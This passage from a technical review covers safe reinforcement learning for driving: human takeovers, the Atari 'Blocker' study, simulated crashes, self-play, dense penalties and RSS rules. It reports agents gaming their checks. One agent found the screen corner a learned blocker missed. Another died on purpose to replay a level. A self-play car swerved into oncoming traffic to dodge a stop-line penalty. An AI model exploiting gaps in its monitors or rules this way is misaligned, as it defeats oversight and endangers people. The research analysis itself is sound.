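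With human interventions, the person decides when to step in, whereas in the theorems about mentors the agent decides when to ask. A person can catch dangers the agent can't recognize, but has to notice them in time.

### Blocking catastrophes in three Atari games

Nobody can watch an agent for the whole of its training, so in 2017 Saunders and colleagues tested whether a program could learn the supervisor's job. They used three Atari video games and defined one kind of catastrophe in each. The catastrophes were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong; shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders; and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, which mostly happens when the Coyote catches the player.

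For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and oversaw the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The researchers set its threshold so that it was more likely to block a harmless action than to miss a catastrophic one.

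Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

A comparison agent that received the penalty but was not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because of the same forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had found. The blocked agent also forgot, and it kept attempting a catastrophe about once in a hundred episodes. But the Blocker was a separate network that had finished training, and it stopped every attempt.

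Pong was easy because the catastrophe depends only on where the paddle is, and 120 labelled examples were enough for the Blocker to learn that. The same Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Deaths in Road Runner are more varied, and the agent could score more by finding the ones the Blocker missed, because dying at the right moment let it repeat the first level, where it earned more points than on the second.

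The first Blocker for Road Runner worked well for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote. This position looked different from the training examples, which is presumably why the Blocker allowed it. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames. A Blocker retrained on the corrected labels cut the death rate by a factor of 20, so human labelling errors probably explain much of the original failure.

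A driving agent could get past a learned blocker in the same way. If cutting in closely saves time, training will favour the close cut-ins that the blocker fails to stop, and these are likely to be ones its human labellers never saw.

### Takeovers as a signal for driving

In Pong, the game could be paused for the 0.8 seconds the human needed to judge each frame. A moving car makes ten decisions a second and can't stop for each one to be judged, so a supervisor lets it drive and takes the wheel for a while when something looks wrong.

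Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to predict when a takeover would be needed. Their method, SafeDAgger, extends DAgger, in which the learner drives while a reference driver labels every situation with the action it would have taken itself. SafeDAgger adds a *safety policy* that predicts from the camera image whether the learner's steering will differ from the reference driver's by more than a set amount. If so, the reference driver takes over, and only these moments become new training examples.

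In a racing simulator, a learner trained by plain imitation drove without fault when the safety policy could hand control to the reference driver. The policy did so 7 percent of the time on empty tracks and 11 percent in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner no longer needed this help. A version that predicted disagreement one second ahead gave similar results.

The reference driver was a program with exact knowledge of the other cars' positions, so the experiment provides little evidence about human supervisors. The label also measures disagreement about steering rather than danger. In the braking example, a careful driver and one who never brakes both steer straight ahead, so the safety policy would rate the whole approach as safe. Zhang and Cho note that another measure of disagreement could replace theirs.

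In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with takeovers by a safety driver in a real car. The small electric car had one forward-facing camera and drove on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The reward was the car's forward speed, and each episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the agent in effect maximized the distance it covered before a takeover. After 11 training episodes and 15 minutes, it drove the whole stretch without a takeover.

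Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as when somebody else wants to use the road. Kendall and colleagues therefore gave the driver an "undo" command, which deleted the episode and restored the network to its earlier state. Without this command, the agent would have received a lower return even though it had driven correctly.

### How early the supervisor has to decide

The car in the experiment was limited to 10 km/h. At that speed, it travels less than 3 metres while a driver takes one second to react, and can then stop in about half a metre. Reaction time is a more serious problem at higher speeds.

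In the braking example, full braking has to begin by 1.75 seconds. A supervisor with a one-second reaction time must recognize the danger by 0.75 seconds, when the obstacle is still 45 metres away and impact is 2.25 seconds off. At that moment, a car that will never brake looks the same as one that will brake at 1.5 seconds and stop 5 metres short. If the supervisor waits until 1.5 seconds to see whether the car brakes, and it doesn't, the supervisor's braking begins at 2.5 seconds and the car hits the obstacle at 15.5 m/s.

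The supervisor can avoid this only by taking over whenever the car hasn't started to slow down by 0.75 seconds. Some of these takeovers will interrupt a policy that was about to brake in time, so even a perfectly attentive supervisor will cause some false alarms. The car can prevent them by starting to brake at least 45 metres from the obstacle, although 25 would be enough to stop. On the wet road, where the car needs 50 metres to stop, the supervisor would have to recognize the danger when the obstacle is 70 metres away, half a second before the example begins.

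A display can help by showing the supervisor where the car is about to go. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses such a display in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The system projects the car's path one second ahead, assuming the car keeps repeating its current action, and draws the path on the screen. The supervisor takes over if the path leads into an obstacle or off the road.

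The method then assumes that the person would prefer the same correction to the agent's action in each of the next four states the car was predicted to reach without the takeover, which cover 0.4 seconds. The policy trains on these preferences and on the person's own driving, so it learns about dangerous states that the takeover kept it from reaching.

With real people supervising, the policy completed 76 percent of test drives after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of which people drove. The best earlier method completed 46 percent and needed 4,900 human steps. The human expert completed 95 percent. In a separate test with a trained network in place of the person, dropping the preferences and keeping only imitation cut success from 81 to 42 percent, so most of the gain seems to come from spreading the preferences.

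Spreading the label beyond four or five states made the results worse, because a correction that is right at one moment may be wrong half a second later. The one-second projection would also be too short for faster driving. In the braking example, the projected path first touches the obstacle at 2.0 seconds, a quarter of a second after the last chance to brake. Cai and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and assumed the person always knows the right correction.

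### Training on takeovers that came too late

A learner that copies the driver's actions after a takeover learns to recover from dangerous situations but may keep getting into them. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) argues that training only on what follows a takeover leaves a policy with thin safety margins, and adds training on the moments before the takeover.

Value-based methods can have the same weakness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a real vehicle by assigning a value of +1 to the human's action at each takeover and −1 to the action it replaced, with no other reward. Their algorithm passes these values back to earlier states, so once the policy has learned to brake where the human braked, both that state and the fast approach that led to it have a high value. A driver who regularly brakes at the last moment could therefore teach the car to do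 the same.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has the most realistic data so far, with 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording covers 30 seconds on either side of the takeover. In the raw logs, navigation accounted for 36 percent of takeovers, lane changes for 34 percent and obstacle avoidance for 22 percent, so a large share probably had little to do with danger.

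To compensate for late reactions, the researchers shift the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. They add these shifted paths to a pool of alternatives that includes the car's own plans and random variations of them. A second network, the scorer, learns to give higher scores to paths close to recorded good driving and lower scores to what the car did in the six seconds before a takeover. If an alternative scores clearly higher than the recorded path, the driving model trains on the alternative. This happened for about a third of the moments before takeovers.

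The researchers tested the result on 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the simulated car passed automated checks, mainly for collisions.

| Type of scene | Deployed model | Copying the takeovers | Corrected takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.9 | 84.9 | 92.7 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4 | 79.0 | 82.5 |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.8 | 38.8 | 51.0 |
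| Junction | 67.7 | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| Left turn across traffic | 42.6 | 63.8 | 72.3 |
| All scenes | 70.9 | 75.3 | 81.6 |

Copying the takeovers helped overall but made the car slightly worse in two types of scene, as one would expect if some takeovers were late or unnecessary. The method passed about 76 percent of scenes with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and adding shifts of 2.0 and 2.5 seconds raised this to 81.5 percent. This is consistent with drivers often reacting a couple of seconds late, though the larger choice of paths may also have helped. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths, so the tests don't measure how people would respond to a car that brakes earlier.

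In simulation, a program can stand in for the supervisor and take over as often as needed. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a scripted driver with perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic. It took control for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed too much from the agent's. Four rounds of imitation and preference training on these takeovers raised the agent's success rate on test routes from 25 to 41 percent, after which it stopped improving. The scripted driver's success rate was 83 percent.

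Training too much on takeovers can also damage ordinary behaviour. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this on simulated robot arms. Copying human rescues improved recovery from failures by 29 percentage points compared with the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. But success from normal starting positions fell by 30 points, or by 16.5 points if the training data also included the original demonstrations. Ren and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving the training targets for normal driving unchanged and adjusting only the part of the network that plans the path.

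### What would have happened without the takeover

When a supervisor intervenes, no one sees what would have happened otherwise, so the supervisor's misjudgments of danger go uncorrected. If a nervous supervisor takes over every time the car passes a cyclist, the car learns to avoid passing cyclists, even if it would have passed them safely. The absence of a takeover is also weak evidence of safety, because the supervisor may not have seen the danger.

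*Counterfactual simulation* tries to recover the hidden outcome by simulating what the car would have done if nobody had taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied it to Waymo's 2019 test drives around Phoenix, which covered 6.1 million miles with trained supervisors at the wheel. The method has three steps:

1. The simulator starts from the car's position and speed just before the takeover and runs the software version that was driving at the time.
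2. It checks whether the simulated car would overlap with the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it would, a model of human reactions replaces the recorded path, because the other person might have braked or swerved. If the two still touch, the simulation counts a contact and estimates its severity.

More than 99.9 percent of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The simulation showed 27 contacts that supervisors had prevented, which implies at least 27,000 takeovers. Most had nothing to do with safety, since the count includes every time a supervisor switched off automated driving for any reason. A learner that treated every takeover as a collision warning would therefore almost always be wrong.

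With 65,000 driverless miles included, the cars had 20 real contacts, two of which would have been somewhat worse if the supervisor had not taken over. So the supervisors prevented more than half of the 47 contacts that would otherwise have happened. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries, and nearly all involved a mistake by another road user.

These estimates depend on how the simulator models other people. In one case, a driver came toward the Waymo car at night on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the Waymo car brakes to a stop in its lane and the other car hits it at 29 mph, because the researchers assumed the driver was too impaired or tired to react. If they had assumed the driver would react in time, the simulation would have produced a near miss.

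The model can also miss contacts. It is applied only when the recorded paths overlap, so it can remove a contact from the count but can't add one. If the other driver braked because of something the supervisor did, the recorded path may look safe even though the original situation was not. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some takeovers without a simulated contact might have prevented a collision, for instance if the other driver had been distracted. They predicted one reaction for each situation and suggest that a range of reactions with probabilities would be better.

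According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo checks its simulation by comparing simulated hard braking with real braking on a closed course. This validates the model of the car, but the larger uncertainty is how other road users would behave.

The reconstructed scenes from China are another rough counterfactual test. The deployed model passed 71 percent of them without help, although a person had taken over in each original drive. The share is lower than Waymo's 99.9 percent partly because the researchers chose challenging scenes. In both cases, most takeovers did not prevent a collision, though some will have prevented a near miss or a wrong turn, which these checks don't measure.

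### When takeovers become rare

As a driving agent improves, it gives its supervisor fewer reasons to intervene. Kendall and colleagues already warned that their training signal would weaken for this reason. Saunders and colleagues put the cost of human supervision into a formula,

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days.

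The same problem appears on the road in Waymo's figures, which give one prevented contact in about 226,000 miles. At an average of 20 miles per hour, a supervisor would wait about 11,000 hours for one, or more than five years of full-time work. Collecting 120 prevented contacts would take 27 million miles. Long waits also make it harder to stay alert, and Waymo monitored its supervisors for drowsiness and restricted their phone use.

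Saunders and colleagues suggest getting more labels per hour by using an agent that seeks out catastrophes while a person stands ready to block them. This is harmless in Pong, but on a road it would mean driving badly on purpose and relying on a person to react in time. They also suggest calling the supervisor only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region. The program that decides when to call must then detect every new kind of danger, which is nearly as hard as blocking the action itself.

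Old takeovers remain useful for testing. Waymo adds each one to a library of scenarios and runs later software versions on those scenarios. Ordinary drivers of partly automated cars, like those in the Chinese data, can supply many new takeovers. However, these drivers have less training than Waymo's supervisors, and their takeovers reveal the faults of a different system.

A fleet with no one at the wheel produces no human takeovers. If Waymo had removed its supervisors in 2019 without improving the software, the 27 contacts they prevented would have happened, and the labels would have come from those outcomes. Remote assistants can still judge an action in advance, but in the Austin school bus case the car had to send a request first, and the assistant gave the wrong answer.

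## Letting the crashes happen in simulation

Developers who can't get enough outcome labels from the road can produce them in a simulator, where a reset undoes every crash. The learner can crash as often as it needs to, including in ways no supervisor would allow on the road.

Letting the crashes happen in simulation drops the premise that some outcomes cannot be undone, since a simulation can be reset. It also assumes that simulated outcomes give information about actions the car hasn't tried on the road, which is true only if the simulator produces the crashes the road would. If the simulator leaves out some kind of crash, the first crash of that kind still happens in traffic.

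### Random roads in MetaDrive

Hu and colleagues trained their agent in MetaDrive, a simulator that assembles random roads from straights, curves, ramps and roundabouts. Each collision or lane departure has a cost of 1, which the simulator reports in the same step. Their method, LSTC, keeps the average cost under a limit and adds a second constraint on the next five states. A *validation network* learns to predict whether any of those states will be unsafe, according to rules about speed, time to collision (TTC) and heading. When it predicts an unsafe state, a second Lagrange multiplier raises the penalty.

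At ten decisions a second, five steps last only half a second, but the rules extend the warning. In the braking example, a car at 20 m/s has its last chance to stop at 1.7 seconds. If a TTC below two seconds counted as unsafe under the rules, the car would enter an unsafe state at 1.0 second, and the network could predict this as early as 0.5 seconds. The early warning comes from a threshold that a designer chose beforehand, not from the crash label.

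Hu and colleagues trained on 20 random maps and tested on 20 others:

| Method | Drives that reached the destination | Average cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27% | 1.57 |
| LSTC | 91% | 1.31 |

A car can hit something and still reach its destination. In a separate test on sharp left turns, plain PPO completed all 50 drives but had an average cost of 3.70, compared with 0.12 for LSTC. LSTC's cost of 1.31 outside that test still means an average of more than one collision or lane departure per drive.

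Violations were much more common during training. PPO's cost stayed above 10 per drive for all ten million steps. LSTC's cost fell quickly, and its reward levelled off after about 1.5 million steps, or 42 hours of driving.

At roundabouts and intersections, LSTC had a slightly higher cost than one competing method. Hu and colleagues explain that their more cautious agent waited to give way, and the simulator's simple traffic drove into it. Human drivers in those other cars would usually have stopped. An agent trained on such collisions may learn that giving way is dangerous.

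### Choosing among imitated paths

*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Nuro, combines imitation with safe reinforcement learning. A model trained on human driving proposes several paths, and a risk critic estimates each path's risk of a future collision. If any paths fall below a risk threshold, the agent picks the most useful of those. Otherwise, a recovery policy picks a path with low risk.

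In the braking example, a critic that updates one step at a time needed 14 rounds to carry the collision label back to the last chance to stop. CIMRL uses the Tree Backup algorithm, which processes a recorded run from end to start in a single pass. At each step it weights the recorded outcome by the probability that the current policy would repeat the recorded action, and gives the remaining weight to the critic's estimates for the other actions. If the policy has since learned to brake nine times out of ten, an old crash caused by not braking counts for only a tenth at that step. This way, data from an early, reckless policy doesn't make a careful approach look dangerous.

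Booher and colleagues tested CIMRL in Waymax, a simulator built on recorded Waymo scenes. The agent makes two decisions a second, so training has to link the label to a decision about three steps earlier instead of 13. CIMRL collided in 16.8 percent of scenes, compared with 41.3 percent for the imitation model's most probable path. A standard reinforcement learner without the risk critic or the proposed paths collided in 18.0 percent, so most of the gain over imitation may come from practising in a simulator that responds to the car's own mistakes.

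CIMRL also left the road in 21.7 percent of scenes, compared with 14.2 percent for imitation. Booher and colleagues blame the proposed paths, which are the only ones the agent can choose from. Small errors in the car's heading accumulate until these paths lead off the road.

On 30,000 difficult scenes from Nuro's own data, CIMRL had 18 percent fewer collisions than imitation and got stuck 45 percent less often. The published figures appear to be relative, since imitation scores 100 percent on both measures. With added paths from a rule-based planner, CIMRL got stuck 83 percent less often than imitation but had only 12 percent fewer collisions. The other road users in these scenes don't react, so a car that arrives a second later than the recorded one can get hit while driving correctly. Booher and colleagues therefore don't expect any policy to reach zero collisions. They write that the evaluation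 gave them the confidence to run CIMRL on public roads, but they don't report a collision rate for those drives.

### GIGAFLOW's 1.6 billion kilometres

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) took simulated practice much further. Apple's GIGAFLOW simulator runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One neural network controls every car, cyclist and pedestrian and learns from all of them, an arrangement called *self-play*. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, nearly four times the distance Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. It takes less than ten days on one eight-processor machine and costs under $8,000 at the quoted rate of less than $5 per million kilometres.

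The reward has terms for reaching destinations, keeping to the lane, comfort and red lights, and a collision penalty that is larger at higher speeds. GIGAFLOW draws the weights at random for each agent and gives them to the agent as input. Some agents are barely penalized for collisions, so the others get practice with reckless traffic. Up to 5 percent of agents occasionally can't see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake at random moments. For testing, the designers choose weights that put safety first.

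The agents need to crash many times before they drive reliably. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that self-play agents begin with random behaviour and crash frequently. In one GIGAFLOW test, where a blocked motorway forces several lanes into one, agents drove out of their lanes and crashed after 100 million training steps. After 10 billion steps, they merged from the far lane only some of the time. They merged reliably and without incidents after 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres.

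The network learned little from most of those steps. GIGAFLOW discards about 80 percent of them and keeps the ones where the action was clearly better or worse than the value function predicted. This makes training 2.3 times as fast. Liu and Feng's theorem supports a similar approach, but they define the critical steps by danger, whereas GIGAFLOW selects them by the size of the prediction error.

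The trained agents averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, while human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But in GIGAFLOW's long test, every other road user ran the same network, also set to put safety first, and there was less random disturbance than in training.

The agent collided more often in traffic that GIGAFLOW doesn't control. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged that five were avoidable and the agent's fault. Most of the others began with vehicles already overlapping or involved simulated drivers who swerved into the car. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so even the five avoidable collisions amount to at least one per 900 kilometres. These scenes are probably harder than average driving, and perception errors contributed to some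 of the five. Still, the two rates differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so the figure of 3 million kilometres is weak evidence of how the car would do among other drivers.

Very safe agents also expose errors in the labels. Once real mistakes had become rare, software bugs caused most of the remaining collisions and road departures. Some departures came from gaps of less than a millimetre between pieces of the map. At a rate of one incident in 17.5 years of driving, a bug that occurs once a year would produce nearly all the labels. The developers repeatedly watched recordings of the incidents, removed the bugs they found and retrained.

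### What later self-play systems changed

GIGAFLOW gives its agents the positions of nearby vehicles directly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) used a GIGAFLOW-style policy as a teacher for one that drives from camera images. On a benchmark with realistic images, the student scored 14.6 points higher than a policy that only copied recorded driving. When the car in front slowed to a stop, the student braked and steered around it, while a copying policy failed. The paper's explanation is that recordings contain too few of the states that come just before such a stop.

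Self-play can also produce conventions that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. It rewards agents for driving in ways to which a model of human traffic assigns high probability. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) starts its simulations from recorded Waymo scenes. *TerraZero* (2026) identifies GIGAFLOW's synthetic maps and the uniform way its vehicles move as two other limits.

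Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. Their models were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and were trained on at most 630 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for GIGAFLOW's. On the main CARLA benchmark they scored about 30 out of 100, against GIGAFLOW's 93. Their better model collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW's, so collisions don't explain the gap.

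Much of it came from traffic rules. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations and attributed about 84 percent to a difference in definitions. Their simulator penalizes a car for touching the stop line on red, while CARLA also penalizes one that has crossed the line but not yet fully entered the intersection when the light changes. In the other roughly 16 percent, the agent had learned to avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the stop line, which covers only the lane that enters the intersection. This counted as a success in training, but on a road the car would be running a red light in front of oncoming traffic.

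### Crashes in reconstructed streets

*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a camera-based policy in copies of real streets. It selected 4,305 short clips with dense traffic and a high risk of collision from 2,000 hours of human driving, and turned each into a 3D scene made of millions of small coloured blobs, which a computer can render from wherever the car goes. It used 3,968 scenes for training and 337 for testing.

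RAD penalizes four events: hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, straying too far from the human driver's path, and turning too far from that path's direction. Any of them ends the run, because the rendered images become unreliable afterwards. RAD also adds *auxiliary objectives* that train the policy to correct itself in the right direction. They make harder braking more likely in the steps before a crash with something ahead, and steering to the right more likely in the steps before a crash with a fixed obstacle on the left.

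The published collision ratios correspond to these numbers of test scenes:

| Training | Scenes with a collision, out of 337 |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 48 |
| Both, without the auxiliary objectives | 84 |
| Both, with the auxiliary objectives | 30 |

The 337 scenes were chosen for their danger, so 30 collisions is less alarming than it would be in ordinary traffic. The third row is more surprising, because adding penalties for crashes and deviations did no better than imitation alone until the training also specified a direction for the correction.

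As in Nuro's tests, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the vehicle behind may run into it, even though its real driver would have slowed down. RAD's auxiliary objective then makes acceleration more likely, because the collision came from behind. This could teach a car that braked for a pedestrian to brake less. Mixing in one step of imitation learning for every four of reinforcement learning limits this effect, but only where the recordings contain the right behaviour.

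RAD's successor, *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses one network to propose paths and a second to rank them. The first learned from about 50,000 hours of driving, and the second through reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of 256 dangerous reconstructed scenes, RAD-2 collided in 25.0 percent and RAD in 28.1 percent, a difference of eight scenes, which could be chance. Safety margins improved more. RAD-2 kept its time to collision above one second in 72 percent of scenes, compared with 61 percent for RAD. In a second simulator, RAD-2 collided in 23.4 percent of scenes, compared with 53.3 percent for the imitation planner it builds on.

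### A penalty before the crash

A penalty that arrives only at the crash is called *sparse*. In the braking example, a car that stops 1 metre short of the obstacle and one that stops 20 metres short both get a penalty of zero. A learner that never crashes therefore can't learn from this penalty that the first approach was more dangerous.

A *dense* penalty also responds to what happens before the crash. RAD-2 computes the time to collision $T_t$ at every moment of a run, caps it at $T_{\max}$, and scores the run by its worst moment:

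$$r_{\text{coll}}=\min_t\,(T_t-T_{\max}).$$

Suppose $T_{\max}$ is 3 seconds and the time to collision assumes constant speed. The car that crashes scores −3. The car that stops 1 metre short scores −2.5, because its time to collision falls to half a second at its lowest. The car that stops 20 metres short scores about −0.8. The learner can now improve gradually, and a near miss counts almost as much as a crash.

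Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of reward in CARLA, with training in heavy rain and fog at night. Their dense reward combines safety, progress, comfort and a preference for situations that the car can observe well. The safety part penalizes the car for getting close to other road users or straying from the lane centre. The agent had 0.006 collisions per kilometre (one in 167 km) with this reward and 0.009 (one in 111 km) with penalties only for events such as crashes. The lower rate with the dense reward is expected, but confirming a difference of three collisions per thousand kilometres would take a long test. Both rates are far worse than a human driver's.

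Dense rewards can distort behaviour because they include terms for things other than safety. When Uddin and colleagues raised the weight on progress from 0.3 to 0.5, route completion rose by 2.1 percent, but collisions rose by a third, or 0.002 per kilometre.

A badly chosen dense penalty can even make crashing worthwhile. Suppose a car loses 1 point at every step it spends within 10 metres of another vehicle and 100 points for a collision, which ends the run. Twenty seconds in a queue cost 200 points, so the agent would do better to hit the car in front at once. There is a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a score $\Phi(s)$, with a score of zero once the run is over, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over a whole run, everything cancels except the score of the starting state:

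$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The added terms give guidance along the way, but their total doesn't depend on what the car does, so the best policy stays the same. They also can't correct a reward that was wrong to begin with.

Discounting also distorts what agents learn. At ten decisions a second with $\gamma=0.99$, a reward that comes after a 10-second red light keeps 37 percent of its value, while one after a 60-second light keeps 0.2 percent. At the longer light, an agent may therefore get a higher discounted return by running the light and taking the penalty. To avoid this, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept every red light in GIGAFLOW to 10 seconds or less. They report that the agents still wait at the longer lights that sometimes occur in benchmarks, apparently because they react to the light itself and haven't learned how long it should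 last.

### Simulators that learned from safe drivers

Developers can train a simulator instead of building one by hand. A driving *world model* is a neural network that takes recent camera images and a proposed action and generates video of what would happen next. Most of its training data comes from people who drive safely and includes very few crashes, so the shortage of crash labels on the road also causes errors in the simulator.

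Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *ReSim*, found that earlier world models tended to predict safe but wrong futures. Given a steering command that would take the car off the road, one well-known model generated video in which the car didn't follow it. In an example from *StressDream* (2026), a car was about to hit another vehicle, and a world model trained without collision data made the other vehicle disappear. After further training on collisions, the model predicted the crash.

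An agent that trains inside such a model will learn to exploit the error. If vehicles vanish on contact, driving through them is the fastest route and carries no penalty. This can happen even when the average error is small. If the model predicts 95 percent of collisions correctly but cyclists always vanish in it, the agent will learn to avoid everything except cyclists. The Atari agent exploited a similar gap when it found the one corner its blocker didn't cover.

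ReSim addresses the problem by taking crashes from a conventional simulator. Yang and colleagues added 88,000 clips from CARLA to about 4 million clips of real driving. Some of the CARLA clips show a competent driving program, and others show a car with randomly chosen steering and speed. The added clips total 120 hours, about 2 percent of the data. In a test on Waymo recordings, they reduced the average deviation from the requested path by 27 percent, from 1.18 to 0.86. That test used the actions of good drivers. For unsafe actions, Yang and colleagues relied on human viewers, who preferred ReSim's videos to those of other models for both realism and how closely they followed the command. A video that looks right to a viewer can still show an impact at the wrong moment or with the wrong severity.

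ReSim also uses a second network, trained on CARLA's infraction scores, to turn the generated video into a label. Both the crashes and the ratings of their severity therefore come partly from a hand-built simulator, and both are limited by what it leaves out.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured both missed collisions and false alarms. Its world model predicted a collision in 86 percent of the futures it generated from accident scenes half a second before impact. It also predicted a collision in 8 percent of futures for similar-looking clips of routine driving, and in at most 1 percent for nuScenes, a standard collection of ordinary driving.

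Half a second before impact, however, the car in the braking example is 10 metres from the obstacle, and its last chance to stop was eight decisions earlier. A model that recognizes a crash that late can't help the agent choose when to brake. To do that, it would have to reach the same 86 percent a second or two earlier, when the outcome still depends on the action.

False alarms matter as well, because most driving is safe. If one situation in 100,000 led to a collision, and the model predicted a collision in 86 percent of those situations and 1 percent of the rest, fewer than one in a thousand predicted collisions would be real. An agent that learned from all of them would mostly learn to avoid harmless actions. Developers can reduce the problem by starting from dangerous scenes, as RAD does, but then the agent practises only the dangers they selected.

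### Which harms a simulator contains

GIGAFLOW counts a collision whenever the outlines of two road users overlap, so its designers didn't have to foresee the cause. Agents met unscripted combinations of traffic and learned responses that nobody had programmed, such as moving briefly into the oncoming lane to get away from a tailgater who is speeding up. This kind of practice is among the best ways to learn to avoid collisions between road users whose positions the car knows.

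Training in simulation can't expose an agent to a harm that the simulator doesn't represent. GIGAFLOW detects collisions but doesn't simulate what follows, and RAD ends the run at the moment of impact. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after the impact because its software had misread the collision, and an agent trained in either system would never meet that situation. GIGAFLOW also doesn't model cameras or laser sensors, so it can't simulate the car's own body hiding a pedestrian from them.

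An agent may still handle such a case well by luck. If it has learned to leave more room around pedestrians, it will hit, and therefore drag, fewer of them. A car might also stop for a school bus because it has learned to be careful around large stationary vehicles. But GIGAFLOW's reward has no term for passing a stopped school bus, so nothing in training would correct a car that drove on. To get that label from a simulator, a developer would have to add the bus, its lights and stop arm, and the rule that forbids passing it. The car could then also check that rule before it acts.

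## Constraints stated before the action

A rule stated in advance covers actions the car has never tried. For example, a car with a rule against passing stopped school buses doesn't have to pass one to learn that it shouldn't. Most methods that check actions in advance assume that one safe action is always available, usually braking to a stop.

If constraints are stated before the action, somebody has to supply the knowledge that crashes would otherwise have provided. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, says this requires a model of how the car and everything around it can move, and a formal definition of safety. Both are difficult in traffic, because nobody knows what other road users will do next and "never collide" is too vague for a computer to check. If the definition is too cautious, it may allow only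 useless actions, such as standing still at a junction.

### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, expresses common-sense driving rules, such as not hitting someone from behind, as formulas. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, accept that no car can rule out every accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, given reasonable assumptions about other road users.

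For one car following another, the assumptions describe a worst case. The front car brakes at up to $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{max,accel}}$, and then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder. If their speeds are $v_r$ (rear) and $v_f$ (front), the smallest safe distance is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}.$$

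This is the distance the rear car covers while responding, plus its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by the end of that response, minus the front car's stopping distance. When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must brake as described until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car following this rule never hits the front car. Each unsafe period begins with a gap just large enough for the response to work, so it ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one.

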